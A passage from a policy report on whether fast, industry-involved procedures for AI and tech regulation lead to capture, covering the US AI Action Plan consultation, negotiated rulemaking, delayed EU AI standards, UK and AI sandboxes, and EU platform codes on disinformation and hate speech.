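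Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through information. Their evidence on what commenters wrote is good, but comparing comments at equal length leaves out volume, which is central to Wagner's theory. A comment 2.7 times as long contained about 3.5 times as many citations. A company that sends 60 pages to a charity's six could look modest in the table and still overwhelm the agency. The study also excluded extra attachments, which often contained research papers and news articles, so it may miss more of the volume.

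The sample also leaves out most of the public. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the 10,452 comments that the researchers excluded as too short. Citations show only that commenters offered evidence. Many of the 40 consultations have not yet produced a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test outcomes or say whether officials read or believed the sources. They add that AI companies have a large advantage in lobbying, hearings and the press. Companies that can make their case in meetings have less need to cite sources in written comments.

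### Five weeks to comment on the AI Action Plan

The White House's consultation on its AI Action Plan was among the largest recent ones on AI policy and among the quicker. On 6 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump ordered the plan, the White House's science office asked the public what it should contain. It accepted comments for 37 days, until 15 March. NITRD, the federal research-coordination office that ran the exercise with the National Science Foundation, reported 10,068 eligible responses. The administration published the plan on 23 July, about four months after comments closed.

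The government asked for ideas without offering a draft to criticise, and the plan that followed is advice to federal agencies without the force of law. The government was therefore free to ignore everything it received. But it published the responses in April, three months before the plan, which allows outsiders to compare what respondents requested with what the plan contains. White House (2025) presented the number of responses as a sign of deep public interest in AI.

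The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used AI tools to sort the responses. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes about 93% of submissions to individuals. About 95% of these concerned copyright, often AI's effect on artists, and over 90% were very short and lacked substance. The institute found 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from all the responses. The developers of the most advanced models focused on infrastructure, deregulation and America's position abroad, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

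Not every AI consultation draws a flood of individual letters. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations in three countries and reports that in Australia's, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 24% and non-profit groups 14%. It attributes the differences between countries to how each government publicised and designed its consultation, and to what worried people there.

Several requests can be followed into the American plan or out of it:

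| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| A blanket water permit for data centres | Meta and an industry group | A recommendation for one |
| Exemptions from environmental review | OpenAI, among others | New exemptions for data centres |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Amazon and Google | No override, but agencies should limit AI funding to states whose rules may hinder its use |
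| Support for open models | Meta, among others | A section that encourages them |
| Looser export controls on AI chips | Google, OpenAI and Meta | Stronger enforcement of the controls |
| Protection from AI training on copyrighted work | Nearly all the individuals and many organisations | Nothing |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Nothing |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations | Almost nothing beyond technical work on evaluation |

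The clearest trace of industry's requests in the plan is the water permit. Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, a developer whose building affects a protected stream or wetland needs a permit, which can add a couple of years to a project. For some activities the government grants a blanket "nationwide" permit in advance. PBS's *The environmental consequences of Big Tech's push to ease regulations for AI* reports that Meta and an industry group asked for one to cover data centres. The plan, as quoted by FedScoop, recommends a permit that requires no notice before construction and fits sites "consistent with the size of a modern AI data center". An executive order on the same day directed the Army, whose engineers run the scheme, to review whether data centres need their own permit. In a letter about the order, US senator Adam Schiff (2025) pointed out that nationwide permits exist for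 activities with minimal environmental effects.

A request this specific makes coincidence unlikely, though the administration also had its own reasons for wanting to build data centres quickly. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, by the Georgetown University student Rishi Dinesh, compares the comments of seven large AI companies with the plan. It argues that the similarities cannot be coincidence because the law obliges agencies to consider comments. That obligation covers proposed rules, not general requests for ideas, so it does not support the argument. Dinesh also credits Meta with the section on open models because none of the other six companies had argued for them. But the Institute for Progress counted 156 recommendations on open models across all the submissions, so others had raised the subject too.

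Dinesh traces the plan's pressure on states with strict AI rules to the companies, while *AI in every home*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals' (IAPP) analysis of 755 submissions, lists it among the ideas that came mainly from the administration. Both can be right, because they started from different comments. IAPP looked for themes that ran through all 755 organisations, so a demand from a few very large companies would not appear as one. The plan's text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also directs officials to review old Federal Trade Commission investigations that might burden AI innovation, another provision IAPP found surprising.

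Dinesh uses export controls to show the limits of industry influence, but the example is weaker than it looks because the companies already had much of what they wanted by July 2025. They had complained about the Biden administration's "Diffusion Rule", which limited chip sales country by country, and the Trump administration had announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

The Associated Press's *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) described the plan as relying heavily on Silicon Valley's ideas. We can't tell from the comments how those ideas reached the White House, because the companies had other channels. Dinesh calculated from lobbying disclosures that Meta had spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying of all kinds since 2020.

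More than 9,000 individuals sent comments within the five-week deadline, and the plan still omitted the subject most of them raised, so lack of time does not explain why they lost. They would probably have done little better in a slower notice-and-comment rulemaking, where officials also give little weight to short, repetitive letters. But that process would have required the government to publish a draft, and organisations representing artists could have sued if officials ignored their main objections.

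### Negotiating the draft with industry

American agencies can also involve industry through negotiated rulemaking, which Congress formally approved in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. The agency forms a committee of representatives of those the rule will affect, such as companies, state governments and campaign groups, and a neutral facilitator runs the meetings. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency normally publishes the agreed text as its proposed rule and then takes public comments as usual. Supporters expected quicker rules, because the arguments would come before the draft, and fewer lawsuits, because the likely plaintiffs would already have agreed.

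In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether negotiating rules saves time and reduces lawsuits. By then, agencies had completed 35 negotiated rules. The EPA's took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about three years for its other significant rules. Opponents challenged six of the EPA's twelve negotiated rules in court, and between a quarter and a third of comparable EPA rules made in the ordinary way.

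Negotiated rules should have had an easier time, because agencies were supposed to choose subjects on which the parties seemed likely to agree. Coglianese thought that negotiation added disputes over who deserved a seat, what the committee had agreed, and whether the agency had kept to the agreement. In *Citizen Participation in Rulemaking* (2006), he compared negotiation with other reforms, noted a pattern of high hopes followed by disappointment, and asked whether online public comments would follow it.

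Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to invent negotiated rulemaking, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He objected that Coglianese had counted time when the agency had set a rule aside, which had nothing to do with negotiation. He also argued that the lawsuits were mostly minor or ended in settlement, and were not attacks on what the committees had agreed. Coglianese answered that many lawsuits against ordinary rules also end in settlement, so a fair comparison would have to discount those as well. Coglianese seems right that the same filter must apply to both groups. The dispute over time is harder to settle with only a dozen EPA rules.

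Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein defended negotiated rulemaking on other grounds in the same year. They used interviews with participants in eight negotiated and six ordinary EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the rule, and said they had learned more. This supports the claim that contact between opponents teaches them something. But everyone interviewed had taken part, so we can infer little from their satisfaction about people who did not.

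A 1996 appeals court case shows the danger of binding an agency to a negotiated deal. Companies that administered student loans sued the Department of Education, saying that an official had promised the department would follow the negotiating committee's consensus and that it had then departed from it. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the department to such a promise, writing that it sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". The department could depart from the deal only because the law left the final decision with it.

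Negotiated rulemaking is thus weak evidence that negotiation speeds up policymaking. At least by Coglianese's measure, it did not make the EPA's work much faster when the agency still had to publish a draft and face court challenges. The quick AI procedures save time mainly by skipping those later stages.

### Europe's late AI standards

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. The duties are general, such as managing the system's risks and allowing humans to oversee it, so companies rely on harmonised standards to find out what would satisfy a regulator. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write these standards, then decides whether to list them in the EU's official journal. A company that follows a listed standard is legally presumed to have met the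 duties the standard covers. It may comply in some other way, but then it has to prove that it has met them.

This is co-regulation, and experts from industry do much of the writing. Two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI in 2021. National standards organisations send its delegates, and most experts work unpaid, so it helps to have an employer who will cover the time and travel. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that the committee had 143 members, 55% of them from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Groups that represent consumers and workers may attend with EU funding, but they have no vote. Tripartism requires that such groups have a seat, information and the power to challenge the result, and here they have only the first two.

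Counting who took part does not prove that companies wrote the text to suit themselves. Outsiders have trouble checking because standards bodies sell their documents and restrict access to working drafts. In 2024, in a case partly about toy safety, the EU's highest court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards. The ruling covered finished standards, so it does not give the public access to a committee's discussions.

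The Commission formally requested the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. The committee missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline. The first standard written for the Act, on how companies should manage quality, reached public consultation only in October 2025, ten months before the main duties on high-risk systems were to start. Also in October, CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures to save time by involving fewer people. They gave the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and allowed some standards to skip the final vote.

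The standards work was difficult for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Existing international standards mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself, whereas the Act concerns risks to other people's health, safety and rights. Volunteers from many countries had to agree on new methods for measuring those risks, and the law was still changing during the first year of the work.

The delay then became an argument for postponing the law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards or similar guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and in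 2026 they agreed to postpone the duties on those terms.

Postponement helped companies that wanted lighter duties, and companies had openly asked for it. But a finding of corrosive capture would require evidence that they slowed the committee down on purpose, and that evidence is missing. There was also a reasonable public-interest case for waiting. Without standards, the duties would have been hardest on small providers, which cannot easily pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" human oversight means. The delay left job applicants and borrowers without the protection for up to 16 months beyond the date originally set in the Act.

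The Commission could have avoided this choice by writing its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when the standards bodies fail to deliver acceptable standards on time. A company that follows those specifications gets the same legal presumption. The Commission instead proposed moving the deadline, so being late carried little risk for the committee or the companies with staff on it. Over roughly the same period, the Commission's outside experts, with companies taking part, drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI models in under ten months and finished it before the duties it covers took effect.

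## Financial technology sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, officials and a single firm agree, usually in private, on the terms for testing that firm's product. Public comment, negotiated rulemaking and standards committees instead produce a text that applies to a whole industry. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, opened the first sandbox in 2016 for financial technology ("fintech") companies. More than 50 countries have since opened their own, and governments now use the model for AI. The British scheme has run the longest, and much of the research is about it.

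### How the UK sandbox works

A firm normally needs the FCA's authorisation to sell a regulated financial service, and its application must describe exactly how the product will work. That is awkward for start-ups, which like to try a rough version on a few customers and then change it. The sandbox lets them run this trial with a narrower permission.

Applicants must show that the product is new, would benefit consumers, needs a live test and is ready for one. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, having a dedicated supervisor at the FCA or plenty of compliance staff counts against a firm. Under the current procedure in the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff screen an application within two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials aims to decide within another eight to twelve. Firms cannot appeal. The FCA originally admitted firms in two cohorts a year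 but now takes applications at any time.

Each firm accepted into the sandbox gets a case officer, who helps to design the test and choose the legal tool for it. Most start-ups receive a restricted authorisation, which covers only the activities in the test and caps their volume. The FCA can also explain how a rule applies to the product or waive one of its own rules, but it cannot waive national or international law, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox* page. If neither would help, it can promise in a letter not to discipline the firm over the test, though the letter does not protect the firm from customers' claims.

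Officials add safeguards to suit each product. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a firm that promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or else lend the customer 95% of its value without interest. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital to cover the loans. Most firms that offered automated financial advice had to have a qualified adviser check it. Every firm also needs a plan for ending the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. Tests last about six months, after which the firm reports its results and can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

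The process is not especially quick. An earlier version of *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* allowed six to twelve months for a restricted authorisation, on top of screening and the panel, so a start-up would have waited roughly eight to fifteen months before its test began.

In the first two cohorts, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test. Most were start-ups, most worked in retail banking, and most were based in London. By July 2019 the FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants. A few belonged to large groups such as Lloyds and HSBC.

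### What the sandbox did for the firms

In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) tested whether entering the sandbox helped firms raise money. Comparing firms' funding before and after entry would mislead, because young firms often raise more as they grow. Comparing accepted firms with rejected ones would also mislead, because the FCA picks the firms it finds promising. The FCA also does not name the firms it rejects.

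The study instead used the fact that firms entered in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019. In 2017, for example, it could compare a firm from the first cohort with one that would not enter until July 2018. The FCA eventually accepted both firms, but in 2017 only the first had been in the sandbox.

The main sample contained 56 firms. Over the two years after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more than firms still waiting to enter, or about $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. The effect appeared in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and faded after about two years.

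The estimate for the chance of raising money is more reliable than the one for the amount raised. Firms raised nothing in 94% of the quarters, so the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With that many zeros, the size of the estimated effect depends partly on the units used to measure money. However, they reported a similar effect from a statistical model designed for this kind of data.

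Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and again found an increase of about 15%. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the others, and the sandbox firms were also more likely to obtain patents. But this comparison cannot remove the effect of selection, because the FCA may have spotted strengths that data on age, location and industry did not capture. The timing of entry is not random either. A firm may delay fundraising until it can tell investors that the FCA has accepted it, in which case the sandbox would partly be postponing investment.

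Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox works mainly by giving investors information. Investors know little about a young firm, and less about whether its product is legal, so they worry less if the FCA is supervising it. Consistent with this, the gains were larger for younger firms, and larger from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a firm. Firms also seem to save on legal costs, since those whose chief executive already knew financial law gained about half as much. But the researchers acknowledge that acceptance into the sandbox could also act as a stamp of approval.

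### Funding is not a test of capture

More investment is good for the firm, but Carpenter and Moss's test is whether policy moved away from the public interest. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to measure the effect on consumers and warned that their results do not prove that sandboxes benefit society overall.

Most of the FCA's own measures of success have the same limit. In 2017 it reported that 75% of the first cohort had completed their tests, that about 90% of those were heading for a wider launch, and that at least 40% had found investment. It also reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards, but that is a measure of procedure. A few tests did measure effects on customers. One firm sent money to South Africa at prices 5% to 50% below the best alternative, by its own comparison. In another test, customers of a savings product saved significantly more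 than a comparable group without it. These results are encouraging, but the FCA chose which tests to describe.

There is equally little evidence that the sandbox changed the FCA's rules. The FCA hoped the tests would teach it how to regulate new products, and in its 2017 report it promised to use the lessons in making policy, but it named no rule it had changed as a result. Its later report, *Innovation insights*, repeats that evidence from testing can inform policy. The FCA also never set out to run experiments on its rules with hypotheses and comparison groups. So there is little sign that sandbox firms persuaded the FCA to rewrite general rules in their favour, or that the public got better regulation from the arrangement.

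The clearest evidence of trouble for customers comes from Canada, where provincial securities regulators used sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. A study by the law professor Douglas Sarro, discussed in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen 2025), found that the regulators kept platforms on sandbox terms long after the platforms had supposedly left. The regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. Sarro cautiously concluded that this lends some weight to the fear that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. The main fault was that the temporary terms had no real end. A firm in the UK scheme has to apply to have its restrictions lifted, and the FCA can refuse.

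### Competing for firms, and lending them credibility

Allen, an American law professor who has criticised sandboxes since 2019, thinks that they weaken regulators in ways that funding data cannot show, including through competition between countries. A sandbox advertises that a country is open for business, so regulators may start to judge themselves by the firms they attract. One aim of the FCA's 2015 plan was to keep Britain's place as Europe's leading fintech centre. According to Sarro, Canadian regulators had the legal power to stop the crypto platforms, but using it might have undermined their efforts to look friendly to innovation. If a regulator softens its treatment of firms for that reason, the public may lose protection without any company having asked for it, which is hard to call capture under a test that requires action by the industry.

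Allen also argues that officials who choose and coach a firm become its "cheerleaders", who see the product as the firm does and have a stake in its success. Because only volunteers take part, regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about firms that already comply with the law or those that claim it does not apply to them. This resembles the information capture that Wagner described, except that the cause is a shortage of other sources rather than an excess of paperwork.

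Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call the result "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They mean that a regulator makes a company's products seem less risky through activities that only superficially resemble a real assessment of risk. They give three reasons for thinking that the FCA's sandbox does this:

- A test on a few selected customers cannot reveal what a product will do to the wider financial system.
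- Outsiders cannot see the discussions between the FCA and the firm, so it is easy to release information selectively.
- FCA staff help to shape the product and its safeguards, so they cannot judge it independently at the end.

Their own research illustrates the lack of openness, because the FCA's sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions and referred them to its website. They therefore worked from published documents, and they do not identify a product that passed through the sandbox and then harmed people. They show how riskwashing could happen, and the funding results make one step of it more plausible, since investors apparently treat admission as good news. It is unknown whether customers do too. The FCA seems aware of the problem, because it now tells applicants not to apply if they want an endorsement.

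The FCA protects customers mainly by keeping the tests small, but this also limits what anyone can learn from them. Suppose a product seriously harms one customer in every thousand (an invented figure). A test with 200 customers would have an 82% chance of finding no harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the firm would need about 3,000 customers. If it then launched to 500,000 people, about 500 would be harmed. So a clean test is good evidence that a product works as described and has no common problems, but weak evidence that it has no rare ones.

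Sandboxes may also disadvantage the firms left outside. *The Sandbox Paradox*, by Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell, treats admission as a possible regulatory privilege that gives some firms advantages over their competitors. This would be a form of entry-barrier capture if established firms obtained the places, but in Britain most participants were start-ups, and the selection criteria favour firms with few compliance staff. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also found positive spillovers from the UK scheme, which counts against the idea that participants gained at everybody else's expense. However, rejected firms get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal, so they would struggle to show that the FCA had treated them unfairly.

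### What the firms say about the regulator

Interviews suggest that sandbox firms do not find the FCA easy to influence, contrary to what those criticisms imply. In *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a chapter of a Utrecht University dissertation, Fahy interviewed 21 fintech firms, 15 of which had taken part in the sandbox, and collected 32 questionnaires. The firms valued the FCA's willingness to adjust its requirements to the size of the trial, which lowered the cost of testing. But they said that it would not compromise on the rules themselves, and that trying to change them was pointless. Some had believed the advertising about a "safe space" and were surprised that they still needed authorisation. Several thought the sandbox no faster or easier than the normal route.

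They also came to trust the innovation team but considered the rest of the FCA much less open to new technology. This matters for Allen's argument because a cheerleader in one office has less influence if other staff handle enforcement. Several firms complained that they had to give customers all their documents on paper, which ruled out fully digital products. Fahy attributes this to the settled preferences of established firms, which the FCA seemed unwilling to challenge, rather than to the law. If so, the industry influence came from outside the sandbox and kept newcomers out.

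Fahy's interviews covered only small and medium-sized firms, so they aren't evidence of how the FCA treats large banks in the sandbox. Firms may also overstate how strict a regulator is. But the complaints are specific and consistent with the legal limits on what the FCA can offer.

A 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which Allen cites, found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. Many regulators already run a cheaper alternative, "innovation hubs", which answer firms' questions without relaxing any rules. If advice provides most of the benefit, there is less reason to waive rules.

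### AI sandboxes in 2026

The AI schemes that governments have built or proposed vary on exactly this point. Some only advise firms, and others suspend rules for them.

The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other countries, but lawmakers later allowed another year. These sandboxes are mainly advisory. Officials supervise tests of AI systems and explain the Act's duties. Those duties still apply in the sandbox, but the high-risk ones have been postponed, so some firms will test before they have much to comply with. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the officials' guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable for damage to others. Small firms get priority and usually pay nothing.

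A firm that takes part in the EU scheme receives an exit report, which the bodies that certify or inspect AI products must count in the firm's favour. The FCA, by contrast, discourages firms that want an endorsement. Riskwashing could most easily enter the EU scheme through the exit report, because the public can read it only if both the firm and the authority agree. National authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, but a summary across many firms will not let an outsider check the judgement on any one of them.

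Britain has mostly kept to advice so far. In 2025 the FCA began AI Live Testing, in which firms try AI products with real customers and get guidance on existing rules. The first participants included NatWest, Santander and Monzo, so unlike the original sandbox, the scheme does not mainly serve small firms. The medicines regulator runs a comparable programme for AI medical devices. The UK Government's *Regulatory sandboxes* describes a plan to go further by letting businesses operate under modified requirements for a limited time. The government could then ask Parliament to make successful changes permanent. It had proposed such a scheme for AI, the AI Growth Lab, in October 2025.

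American schemes rely more on regulatory relief. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates agreements that reduce penalties or adjust state rules for a firm during a trial. In January 2026 the state announced one with Doctronic, whose AI would renew certain prescriptions. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, much as advisers checked automated financial advice in London. Texas has a sandbox under a law that also took effect in January 2026. A 2024 federal bill proposed an AI sandbox for financial firms, and another, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create one for the whole economy.

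| Scheme | What a firm gets | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU national AI sandboxes | Advice, and no fines under the Act for firms that follow the plan in good faith | The Act's duties, and liability for damage |
| FCA's AI Live Testing | Mainly advice | Existing financial rules |
| UK Government's planned sandboxes | Modified requirements for a limited time | Safeguards agreed in advance |
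| Utah | Negotiated relief from state rules and penalties | Terms of the agreement, and federal law |
| Texas | Up to 36 months' testing without some state licences or penalties | The state's core bans on harmful AI uses, and federal law |
| Cruz bill (proposed) | Two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years | Rules that the agencies do not waive |

The British evidence supports the advisory schemes more than the waivers. Firms in the FCA's sandbox raised more money even though the FCA could not waive any statute for them, and they valued its guidance. The funding result is also a weak argument for relaxing AI rules. Allen points out that loosening rules makes most sense in industries that attract little investment and produce few new ideas, whereas AI companies have attracted huge investment. Her doubts about whether generative AI is useful have not held up well, but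 this argument does not depend on them. A small developer of medical or legal software may still struggle to find investors, and a sandbox could help it as the FCA's helped small fintech firms.

The cap on customers does not transfer easily to AI either. Officials can limit an AI hiring tool to one employer, or a prescription system to a list of medicines, and count the errors. They cannot easily run a small trial of a general-purpose model already released to millions of people, so sandboxes suit particular uses of AI better than frontier models.

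What happens during a test matters more when the waiver can become permanent. In the FCA's scheme, a firm that gives a flattering account of its trial may win its own authorisation. Under the British government's plan or the Cruz bill, such an account could help to change the rule for everybody, and the firm would be the main source of evidence. A two-year waiver renewed four times would also resemble the Canadian crypto arrangements, where the temporary terms outlasted the trial. Outsiders could test the firm's evidence if governments published each waiver, the reasons for it and the incident data before extending it, and let consumer groups respond.

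## Codes written by online platforms in Europe and Australia

Britain's FCA decides which firms enter its sandbox and on what terms, whereas under a code of practice, companies write rules for a whole industry. When the European Commission asked online platforms for a code on disinformation in 2018, it had no power to impose a stronger one if the platforms' draft was weak. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can reject a code and write a binding standard instead. Comparing the two gives a rough test of whether a regulator's power to impose its own rules affects what companies write.

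### The EU disinformation code of 2018

In May 2018 the European Commission convened a forum with two groups. A Working Group of major platforms, advertisers and the advertising industry wrote the code, while a Sounding Board of journalists, consumer organisations, fact-checkers and academics could only comment. The European Federation of Journalists (EFJ, 2018) lists Google, Facebook, Twitter and Mozilla among the drafters.

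The Working Group finished the *Code of Practice on Disinformation* in about four months. Its signatories "recognise the importance of efforts to" reduce the income of people who spread disinformation, close fake accounts and label bots, but a company could recognise this importance without doing anything new.

The Sounding Board (2018) objected that the text had no common approach, measurable objectives or means of enforcement, and therefore concluded that the code was "by no means self-regulation". The code went ahead anyway. The outsiders had the information and a place in the forum but no power over the result.

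Two years later the official reviews found much the same faults. *Disinformation*, a press release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the Commission's assessment of the first 12 months credited the code with opening the platforms to more public scrutiny. But the companies still disclosed too little and had no common definitions or indicators for comparing them. Statewatch's *Assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* reports that national media regulators complained that the measures were too general and the signatories too few. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Disinformation* adds that the regulators suggested a legal backstop might be necessary.

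### A stronger text with fewer commitments

The Commission published detailed guidance in May 2021 on how to fix the code. Thirty-four signatories presented a new version in June 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Fact-checkers and civil society groups had joined the revision, and the largest platforms now had to report every six months against set indicators. EU lawmakers had by then agreed on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

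The companies therefore rewrote the code knowing that a law was coming, but each signatory still decided which commitments to accept (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Disinformation*). Mündges and Park (*But did they really?*, 2024) checked the first reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter filed under the new version and found that the companies had only partly met their reporting obligations.

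Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. The code had no penalty for leaving. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly over its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The code covers both subjects, but the fine was for breaching the DSA, which applied to X whether or not it stayed in the code.

In January 2025 the remaining signatories asked the Commission to recognise the code as a "code of conduct" under the DSA, and the recognition took effect on 1 July. Independent auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they signed. In return, the Commission says in *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* that full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk. A platform can stay out, but it may then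 have to show that its own measures are as effective.

The signatories left the wording almost unchanged from 2022, according to the code's Transparency Centre. The platforms did change how much of it they signed. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the documents that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok filed for 11 services in 2022 and in January 2025. It counted 132 measures, including four commitments with no measures beneath them.

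| Subject | Average number of measures signed, 2022 | Average, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Where adverts appear | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code itself | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |
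| All | 76.8 | 52.8 | −31% |

By 2025, more than half of the measures the average service had signed up to were about running the code, and the rest dealt with disinformation.

Google dropped fact-checking from Search and YouTube, saying the measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable". Microsoft's LinkedIn also dropped it, saying it was out of proportion to the service's risks, although LinkedIn's own 2024 risk assessment rated election-related risks as high. TikTok made its remaining fact-checking promises conditional on other platforms keeping theirs. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" as a reason for cutting back some promises to users, which is direct evidence that the prospect of enforcement made at least one company promise less.

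Other reasons for the fall were more defensible. About a fifth of it came from political advertising, which Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they no longer allowed. Democracy Reporting International replied that bans also need checking, since political actors had evaded TikTok's during the Romanian elections. Democracy Reporting International is a signatory that wants a strong code, and its count gives trivial and important measures the same weight. But the documents are public, so others can repeat the count.

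The companies might have retreated even if the code's legal status had not changed. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States, shortly before an American administration hostile to European platform rules took office. Whatever the cause, the policy moved in the companies' direction through their own deliberate choices, which meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. Whether it also moved away from the public interest depends on whether fact-checking serves the public, and people disagree about that.

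In March 2026 the signatories published their first reports since the conversion. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the 2025–2026 audit cycle is the first to cover the code. QuotaClimat, a French group concerned with climate information, joined the code in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation, as Torrente (2026) announced in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*.

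Outsiders can check more than they could in 2018. For a time, only the platforms' reports showed how many researchers had asked for data under the DSA and how many the platforms had refused. But every platform dropped the commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers for access to more sensitive data, and auditors can examine only the commitments a company has signed.

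### The EU hate speech code and its scores

The Commission agreed an earlier code with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in May 2016. The companies promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove what was illegal. Wahl's *Commission Satisfaction with Application of Code of Conduct* describes how a network of civil society groups tested the companies. For some weeks the groups reported posts they believed were illegal, then recorded how quickly each company responded and whether it took the post down.

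| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

Neither column measures how much hate speech was on the platforms. The removal rate also has no correct value, because it is a share of the posts that the groups reported, and no court ruled on those posts. A company that removes 64% may be wrongly leaving up the rest or rightly rejecting those complaints. Removal rates also varied with severity. In the 2021 round, platforms removed 69% of posts that called for murder or violence, according to eucrim's *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*, and a smaller share of milder ones.

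The early rise probably had several causes. The companies started from a low base, and the Commission published each one's results by name. Germany was also preparing a law, passed in June 2017, that allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts. Removals doubled between the first two rounds, while German ministers were pushing for the law but before it passed.

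Staff cuts under Musk cannot explain the later fall at Twitter, since the groups ran the 2022 test in the spring and he bought the company in October. The decline was also general, with only TikTok reviewing reports faster than the year before, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). One plausible explanation is that the code gave companies no reason to stay at 90%, since they had promised to review a majority of reports within 24 hours and 64% still met that promise. Their attention may also have shifted to the DSA. Companies may also have tried harder while the groups were testing them. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online* (2020) noted that comparable tests at other times had produced different results.

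The signatories revised the code and brought it under the DSA in January 2025. They still promise to review at least half of the reports within 24 hours. In the first test of the new version in November and December 2025, the five platforms that received reports met that target. All except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because the reporting groups had used the wrong channel. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns against comparing the results with earlier rounds. According to Compact, five of the seven largest signatories included the code in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok did not, and X gave no results for individual commitments.

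### Australia's power to refuse

Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 lets the eSafety Commissioner ask industry associations to write codes for eight parts of the online industry, such as social media, messaging, search and app stores. The Commissioner can register a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". A registered code binds every company in that part of the industry, including those that did not help write it.

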